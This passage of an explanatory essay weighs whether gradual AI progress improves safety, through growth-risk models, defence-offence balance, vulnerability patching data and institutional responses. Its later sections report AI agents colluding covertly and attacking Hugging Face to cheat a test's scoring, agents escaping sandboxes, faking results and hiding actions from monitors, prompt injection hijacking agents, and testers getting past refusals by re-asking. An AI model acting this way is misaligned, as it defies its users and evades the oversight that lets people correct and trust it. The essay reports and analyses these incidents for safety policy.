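When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because people soon have nearly all the well-being that consumption can give them. But a large enough fall in ordinary deaths can outweigh a large risk of extinction, because Jones treats death in an AI catastrophe as no worse for a person than death from cancer. He acknowledges that many people think a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that this view would lower his cutoffs.

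If these models are right, a period of moderate growth would make people less willing to accept risk as they became richer. With a γ of 2, people today should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7 percent for 10 percent growth, but less than 0.8 percent once their consumption had doubled. But the same growth might make cures for cancer and heart disease look close, which would give people a good reason to gamble on more powerful AI. Jones calculates how much risk is worth accepting, but greater caution would not protect people if nobody were able to stop AI development.

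Jones left out the option of waiting while safety improves. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added the option to pause. According to a correction from August 2025, the original code missed the best solutions, and pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Whether anyone could buy the safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society should spend to reduce the risk. The US government values a life at around $10 million, which implies that a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person. Jones assumes a one-off extinction risk of 1 percent, to be faced in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy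 is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, even if people care nothing for future generations.

That enormous effort lowers the risk from 1 percent to only 0.67 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much AI risk a given sum would remove, so his figures are better evidence that safety would be worth a lot of money than that spending could achieve it. The first version of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) had also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

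Actual spending is far below these levels. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work done mainly for other reasons. Even a thousand times as much would be about 0.1 percent of output.

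The models also assume a single planner who weighs everyone's interests. Real people would disagree about how much risk to accept, since Jones's formulas imply that the poor should take bigger gambles than the rich to reach a high standard of living. Jones also notes that AI laboratories' decisions do huge harm to others. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made a related objection in a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries that fear conquest will pay for dangerous technology however rich they are.

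The planner also adjusts immediately. In the simulation, technology advances by about 65 percent from today's level before the planner makes the first sacrifices for safety. That takes 25 years at 2 percent growth, but would take less than three at the pace of a four-year doubling. One doubling later, the planner would give up at least a third of potential output. By comparison, Jones puts the economic loss from limiting Covid deaths in the United States at about 4 percent of output. Governments have redirected a third or more of output within a few years during world wars, but the threat was then visible to everyone.

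### Growth that comes from the dangerous technology

Some commentators apply the general result directly to AI. *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post subtitled "the solution to AI risk", repeats Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that concern for survival should usually favour faster technological progress. But their main result is about an acceleration that brings every technology forward together, vaccines as well as engineered viruses. In a run-up to superintelligence, AI would advance faster than other technologies, and AI is the source of the risk. It might speed up protective technologies too, but the model doesn't guarantee that they would advance equally fast.

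General growth also makes people richer before they face the danger, whereas growth from AI comes only after they have started taking the risk. In the simulation, a one-off risk of 1.1 percent was enough to cancel the benefit of a ten-year leap. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. At those odds, the greater caution that comes with wealth would not be worth the risk.

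This comparison assumes that people could avoid the gamble. If AI is coming anyway and is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, bringing it forward adds no transition risk and shortens humanity's exposure to other threats. If people have to go through a period of peak risk, a high peak is a reason to get through it quickly, although a commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that hurrying would stop making sense if risk is low today and the coming peak is very high. Delay helps only if it gives people a chance to lower the peak. The same commenter mentioned that they could lower it without slowing growth, by devoting a larger share of resources to safety.

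Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that people stay in control of policy throughout. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point this out and add that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. In their own two formulas, which they consider more conservative, the hazard rises with consumption, either logarithmically or towards a fixed ceiling. Because the hazard never falls as people get richer, continued growth makes an eventual catastrophe certain. The formulas show that the optimistic result depends entirely on somebody choosing to spend on safety and being able to do so, but they don't show that a rich society would fail to protect itself.

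### Slower growth as time for safety research

The case for delay is strongest if safety research needs time more than money. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that it does. (FAI is "friendly AI", an early term for AI with goals that are good for people.) He thought safety depends on a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers can't shorten the work much, whereas developers of unsafe AI can divide their work among many teams and make more use of raw computing power. Faster growth therefore helps them more, even though it also pays for safety research. He said he would rather have unfriendly AI arrive by default in 2055 than in 2035.

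Suppose that building dangerous AI takes 30 times the field's current yearly effort, and that this effort grows with the economy. Dangerous AI will then arrive in about 20 years at 4 percent growth and about 26 years at 1 percent. If safety requires twelve discoveries in sequence, each taking two years, it will be ready after 24 years, which is in time only if the economy grows at the slower rate. This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case in which safety improves regardless of economic growth.

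Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's argument depends on many separate claims, and put the chance that all of them are true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps. Other commenters on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* pointed out that chip research already had plenty of money and safety research had very little, so additional wealth might help safety more. The AI labour Christiano hopes for might also weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because it could work through a long series of insights in less calendar time, though slow experiments and human checking would still limit its speed.

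One commenter argued that slow growth would make the outcome worse if safety depends on influential people cooperating and thinking ahead. In a stagnant economy, voters might accept more technological risk to get growth back, and they might be less willing to listen to cautious experts or pay for their work. Another commenter doubted that humane values would last in a world that rewards cooperation only weakly. These arguments support a run-up only if most people share in the gains, since 20 percent growth that left many out of work could cause as much resentment as stagnation. Stagnation might instead make people more sceptical of new technology. Neither side had data to settle the matter.

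Yudkowsky wasn't proposing to slow the world economy deliberately, and the case for doing so has weakened since 2013. Investment in AI has soared while the world economy has grown at its ordinary rate, so slower economic growth would probably give safety researchers little extra time, and it might still make people less willing to cooperate.

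## Can defences built with AI keep pace with AI threats?

Money makes people safer only if it pays for defences that work, and the most obvious defence in a run-up to superintelligence is AI itself. Christiano expects a world with many capable AI systems, where people are protected mainly because their own systems are nearly as good as the most dangerous one. On this view, the run-up helps mainly by providing AI-run defences, and much less by making society richer or sturdier. These defences work only if defenders hold most of the capable AI, can trust it, and use it before attackers have the same abilities.

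### Copying an unaligned AI

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. Using an argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each ends up with as much of it, and people keep 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

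The argument depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI uses, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Most ways of getting rich seem to meet this condition. If an unaligned AI can make a fortune by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the profits into its owner's account. An AI might also gain by working only with partners who share its goals. A majority can copy that strategy, but a minority can't because it has fewer potential partners.

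Christiano says the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough that people can act as if it were, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He also points out that a majority can often stop a minority without copying it. Governments, for example, fight counterfeiters without forging banknotes themselves.

One of the eleven failures is that people want things besides influence. Suppose the unaligned AI has 1 percent of all resources and puts all of it into gaining influence, while people have the other 99 percent, put in a tenth of it and enjoy the rest. The AI's 1 percent then competes with people's 9.9 percent, so its share of influence rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss and thinks the majority could recover some of it, for example by taxing savers.

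### Where copying fails

Taylor's argument concerns contests over a fixed total, in which one side can gain only what another loses, but threats and wars can destroy part of the total. In one of Christiano's examples, a group with 1 percent of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and the holders of the other 99 percent can't copy this strategy. An AI that doesn't need a living planet could likewise threaten to release an engineered plague. People could make a plague too, but that wouldn't protect them from the AI's. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this kind of bargaining would be, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

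Defenders who hold most of the world's resources can still lose if defence takes far more resources than attack. With 99 percent of the total, they have 99 times as much as an attacker with the rest, so they can keep up as long as blocking an attack takes less than 99 times as much as launching it. But suppose they have to guard a thousand targets, guarding each one takes as much as attacking it, and the attacker needs to hit only one. Defence then takes a thousand times as much as attack, and a 99 percent share isn't enough.

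Christiano considers misalignment the most important way the assumption could fail. If people can build smart AI but can't align it, building a smarter AI is a good move for an unaligned system but a bad one for everyone else. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever AI is used for defence. An AI that protects a computer network needs deep access to it, so an untrustworthy AI is itself a vulnerability. In some of the worst incidents of 2026, the attackers were AI agents that their developers were testing.

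Outsiders can also turn a well-behaved agent against its owner through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities retrained agents on a larger collection of such attacks to make the agents more resistant, but they became easier to hijack in three of four tests.

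In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, argued that human control is a handicap. An AI that defers to its users has to respect their mistakes, which may include failing to understand a subtle strategy that the AI needs to copy. An unaligned AI has no such restriction and can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that users wouldn't have to approve every move, because they could tell their AI to make money and ensure that they stay in control of the company and its profits. That would remove much of the delay caused by human approval, but users would be relying on an AI whose actions they can't follow, so the reply works only if alignment is already good. Christiano also worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

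### The adaptation buffer

The strategy-stealing argument barely addresses timing, which matters a great deal when attackers and defenders get the same tools on different dates. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) calls the gap between those dates an adaptation buffer. Toner, who works on AI policy, was responding to a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting models from theft and building safeguards into them.

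Toner thinks such controls can't work for long, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough garden is a suspect. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Society can instead use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it.

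The buffer helps only if it is long compared with the time preparation takes. Suppose a new hacking ability takes four months to spread from the leading laboratories to everyone, and repairing the systems it threatens takes twelve months. The last systems to be repaired would be exposed for eight months. If AI progress doubled in speed while laggards stayed just as far behind in capability, the four-month buffer would shrink to two months.

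| | Buffer | Time to repair | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| AI progress twice as fast | 2 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| AI progress and repair both twice as fast | 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| AI progress twice as fast, repair six times as fast | 2 months | 2 months | none |

If repairs proceed at a steady rate, defenders in the starting case have fixed a third of the systems by the time attackers get the ability, but only a sixth in the second row. The third row supports the argument for a period of moderate growth before superintelligence, because exposure falls when AI speeds up repair as much as everything else.

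Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay openly available versions by months or years, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts before anybody has them. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because it was clearly foreseeable.

Toner partly agrees, in some cases, with people who argue that defenders with the newest models will always beat attackers with older ones. But the organisations with the best AI are rarely the most exposed to attack, and a water company with no staff to run a new model gains nothing from it.

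She doubts that adaptation would be enough if several threats arrived within a few years, and she doesn't apply the idea to AI takeover. If the leading AI is itself the attacker, there is no buffer, because the threat arrives as soon as the capability does and everyone else's AI is weaker. People would then need well-behaved systems that are already strong and close behind the leading AI, as Christiano hopes they will be.

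*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, sorts ways to prepare by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a hospital, these might be prosecuting hackers, securing the hospital's network and keeping paper records so that doctors can still work. Of these, only securing the network depends much on good AI.

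Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that people deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence, an approach he calls d/acc. His examples include secure software, better ways to check information, and air filtration that makes diseases harder to spread. He prefers tools that protect everybody without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. In a 2025 follow-up, he discussed an emergency option to cut the world's available computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two. That would lengthen the period before superintelligence, but it would also take computing power away from defenders.

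### How far behind open models are

The length of the buffer depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a model after release, and users can often remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests of ability. An earlier Epoch estimate put the gap at three months.

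In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in hacking specifically at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that normally require ten years of experience. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

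AISI also tested longer attacks on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. No one was defending the network, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

Attacking with open models is also cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. V4-Pro didn't get as far, however. It also sometimes refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

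The lag may be longer for the most advanced skills. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The institute warned readers not to treat its estimate of the lag as a prediction of when open models will match them. A lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November 2026. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, a newer open model from China. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

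### What early access has achieved

Anthropic used this lag by keeping Mythos Preview from the public and, in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations early access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

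Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent.

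Anthropic gave the average time to patch a serious flaw as two weeks, but that average can include only flaws already patched. It expected many more patches soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days to patch a flaw. It acknowledged that people could no longer verify and fix flaws as fast as AI found them. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Later counts support his first complaint. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 disclosed flaws of all severities. To the company's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12 percent, which is no better than the share of serious flaws patched by May.

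An outside count found even fewer fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 in Anthropic's public register, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the flaws reported to maintainers, and 0.6 percent of the 37,966 that Anthropic said it had found. Only 15 were new since September. More than a quarter of the register's entries were duplicates or reports that Anthropic had withdrawn. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the reports he received. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six, all minor.

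These figures suggest that the repair time in the earlier table is optimistic. Anthropic disclosed about 5,000 of its roughly 38,000 findings in seven months. Disclosing the rest at that pace would take nearly four more years, although many would be duplicates or mistakes. In October the company released a tool that lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, which should shorten Anthropic's queue. Garrity complains that this moves the work onto the volunteers the project was supposed to help.

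Others may find the same flaws in the meantime. VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, has seen researchers independently discover flaws that AI had already found. A defender who finds a flaw first may therefore not have long to fix it.

### From a patch to a protected system

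Companies that own their code have responded much faster. Microsoft fixed about 100 flaws a month in 2025. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 and credited AI with finding so many, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. Business customers of an Anthropic tool that runs on a weaker, publicly available model patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

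A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. Administrators test updates before installing them because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* describes a Microsoft security update from April that could make some servers restart repeatedly. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now offers paying customers AI-written patches before its engineers have finished checking them. Those customers have to choose between installing a patch early and leaving the flaw open until the checks are done.

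Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong. Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant reported in November that at least one group of attackers no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. If that becomes common, administrators will have less time to install each update, while the number of updates keeps rising.

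The surge in newly discovered flaws has not so far brought a similar rise in known attacks. On the podcast Open Source Security in August 2026, Garrity said the number of flaws that attackers actually use was not growing from year to year. In November, Hackaday relayed a count of about 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, of which only about 200 were on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. That list misses attacks that nobody has noticed. Spies, for example, used one flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed. Still, these figures count against attackers already being ahead. Attackers may have had more flaws than they needed even before AI found new ones, or the best tools may not have reached them yet, in which case the buffer still exists.

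### Why biology is harder

A software company can copy a fix to a million computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested in people, manufactured and injected. Covid supports Yudkowsky's point that designing vaccines faster would change little. Moderna's scientists designed theirs within days in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until December. AI could save much more time by helping to run trials or build factories, but those steps would still be slow.

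A biological attacker faces physical obstacles too, since making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill. But unlike a defender, the attacker has to succeed only once, because a contagious disease spreads by itself.

The best biological defences are therefore ones people can prepare before they know what the threat is. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is no expert and offers these only as a sketch. None requires AI as good as the attacker's, but most require money, factories and governments willing to pay for protection against something that may never happen.

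In biology, a period of moderate growth before superintelligence would help mostly by making society more resilient, since growth could pay for stockpiles and spare production capacity. Even in cybersecurity, where AI-run defence should work best, defenders have so far been short of people to check and install patches.

### When the gap is widest

In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested treating the extra resources needed to make AI safe as varying with AI's capabilities. The same idea can apply to defence. Weak AI does little harm, so protecting against it takes few resources. Very capable AI that people could trust might check and repair software before anyone used it, which would make protection easy again. Defence would then need the most resources in between, when AI is much better at finding weaknesses than people and institutions are at fixing them.

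Cybersecurity seems to be in that middle stage now. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but says there are new risks while vulnerabilities are found quickly and patched slowly. The danger in biology could peak later, and defences might lag behind threats for longer because factories and clinical trials are harder to speed up than software.

If the dangerous stage covers a fixed range of AI ability, faster progress gets people through it sooner but gives them less time to prepare. Suppose the stage lasts 24 months and requires 24 units of repair work, and institutions can do 1.25 units a month. They finish with almost five months to spare. If AI progresses twice as fast but institutions work at the same rate, they have done only 15 units when the stage ends. A period of moderate growth helps if the money and AI labour it provides speed up repair at least as much as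 they speed up AI progress. Microsoft increased its monthly output of fixes more than tenfold in a year, while volunteer maintainers were asking Anthropic to send them fewer reports.

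## Do visible accidents and disruption lead institutions to act?

More money and better defences protect people only if someone with authority decides to use them. Christiano's safety case assumes that companies, regulators and legislatures will make those decisions because of what they see during the run-up to superintelligence. People who share his view put particular hope in warning shots, which are visible AI failures that fall short of catastrophe but could prompt people to act. An attack by AI agents in July 2026 fits that description and provides some evidence of how institutions respond.

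### Why an accident might persuade people

An accident reaches people who would never read an argument about AI risk. It makes the danger harder to dismiss as speculation and gives legislators something specific to forbid. If AI improves gradually, outsiders also have a better chance of noticing that a project is becoming dangerous while they can still impose controls on it. In a fast takeoff, the outcome may depend entirely on one team's judgement.

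Legislatures can act quickly after a big enough shock. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Yudkowsky, in his exchange with Christiano, used the same attacks to argue that a smaller disaster may not bring a proportionate response. He said that nobody has to kill 100 people by crashing a small plane into a building before somebody else kills 3,000 with four large ones. Even if there was such a forerunner, he said, the world plainly didn't react to it on the same scale. A useful warning shot therefore has to be bad enough to shock people but mild enough to leave them able to act. A gradual takeoff makes such an accident more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

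### Alarm without the right measures

Yudkowsky also doubts that a shock that holds everyone's attention will lead to helpful measures. When he was writing in September 2021, in the second year of Covid-19, the US Food and Drug Administration was still working at what he called its "leisurely pace", and rich countries weren't hurrying to build more vaccine factories now that they had mostly secured their own doses. He granted that the world was arguably freaking out, but politicians weren't even discussing the steps he thought obviously followed. "They have their own ways of reacting," he wrote. He suspected that people who expect a sensible response to AI are imagining a world full of people like themselves.

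Covid is a mixed precedent. Governments closed schools and workplaces within weeks, at enormous cost, and some paid for vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. They were much worse at changing the procedures that slowed the rest of the response. AI should be easier to handle in one respect, because a government would need to give orders to only a handful of companies to stop the most dangerous training runs, whereas slowing a virus took the cooperation of billions of people. But doctors knew roughly what works against a respiratory disease, and, as Christiano pointed out, there is no known fix for alignment that anyone could demand.

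### What harmless steps teach people

In a gradual takeoff, people also see a long series of powerful systems that don't cause disasters. Each one is some evidence that the people who worried were wrong, and those who have lived comfortably with AI for years may come to treat warnings as alarmism.

Their reasoning need not be careless. Suppose people think there is an even chance that one of the next ten models will be catastrophic, with no idea which. Each model then carries a 5 percent risk. After nine harmless models, they should lower the chance of a catastrophe from 50 percent to about 9 percent, so they have good reason to feel much safer. But all of the remaining risk now falls on the tenth model, which makes it nearly twice as risky as the first one seemed.

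Splitting progress into small steps doesn't remove the risk either. A developer can truthfully call the risk of each step small, but these risks add up over many steps, just as state risk adds up over many years.

Scientists have tended to check for catastrophic risks when there was an obvious moment to do it. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere before anyone set one off, and CERN reviewed the safety of its largest particle collider before switching it on. Gradual progress in AI has no such moment unless developers create one by deciding in advance which abilities should make them stop.

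But familiarity can also make people more cautious. People have lived with nuclear power stations for decades, and nearly everyone expects them to have elaborate safety systems, partly because of accidents such as Chernobyl. The period before superintelligence would probably include both harmless systems and accidents, and it is hard to predict which would shape opinion more.

### Two clocks

Even people who draw the right lesson need time to act on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, compresses the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into ten years in a thought experiment. In this scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his reply to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have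 chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

AI would speed up technology far more than it speeds up parliaments, courts or the people in them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this asymmetric acceleration and compares it to living through an ordinary century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If technology advanced ten times faster and people also thought and argued ten times faster, the same history would take a tenth of the time. The paper doesn't claim that such rapid progress is worse than ordinary progress. It predicts that AI advisers will help, though people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

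Institutions take time to act, so even a period of great progress before superintelligence may still give them little time to respond. Congress took 22 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, its main reform of American finance. In 22 months, world output would grow by 37 percent if it were doubling every four years, and would more than triple if it were doubling every year.

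The same problem limits what safety tools can achieve. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away and, without better tools, people would lose control of AI in five. Better tools might prevent that for a while, but they can't add more than five years unless they also delay superintelligence. Researchers with AI assistants might do decades of work in those five years, while a legislature would go through two or three elections.

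### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their instructions.

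Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that outsiders had thought one or two agents were responsible until the investigators published their report on 26 August. Even Cotra had expected to find only a few, she wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She called it a major warning shot and feared it might be the last clear one, because later agents could be better at hiding what they did and companies could play down what they found.

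Some readers of her post saw a more ordinary failure, and one asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. That would have been a sensible precaution, but it would only have contained the agents' behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

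The public learned the scale of the attack only because OpenAI let outside investigators onto its premises for six days. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The earlier incidents in training were outside their remit. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, and at that rate accidents could become as routine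 as harmless releases.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. New safeguards add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But OpenAI told reporters that these safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so the attack may have hastened measures that the company would have taken anyway. OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it would slow Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this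 might be the first such commitment by a leading developer over hacking risks.

OpenAI seems to have learned something from the pause. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test that uses the hardest tasks from the July evaluation and tempts models to attack surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, did so in 56 percent of runs with its normal safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and cleared it for release on 1 September, four days after restarting a large training run that it had kept on hold beyond the two-week pause.

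This is the kind of progress that Christiano hoped small failures would make possible. However, OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and modelled it on a failure it already knew about. Later that month, another of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had praised the original Astra for reliably staying within scope.

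After the September escape, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences, and they found unknown software flaws, broke out of their enclosures and reached the live internet. The pause, which ended on 1 October, lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood also disclosed that a pilot review they did earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

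Both pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI alone decided when to end them. Together they lasted 25 days, and the August pause covered only some training. They still show that a leading developer will stop work, at some loss to itself, when it is alarmed by its own systems, which many pessimists would not have predicted.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A coordinated slowdown would require rivals under heavy commercial pressure to agree, which neither man could bring about alone. Companies can also withdraw such promises. Axios noted that in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment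 to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it.

### What governments did

The White House also chose voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as an endorsement of corporate self-policing. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and review by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement.

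Two months later the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December and "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In October Trump had also set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during testing.

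The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has stronger powers. The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents in its investigation of several AI companies. The investigation may not be a response to the July attack, though, since Axios reported that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

Congress proposed AI laws quickly but passed none. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also override state AI laws, so it could weaken some protections while adding others.

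States have passed the rules that bind developers. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists laws in four states. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal reporting of risks and protects whistleblowers. Neither California's law nor New York's was a response to the attack, since California's had taken effect six months earlier and New York's was final by April.

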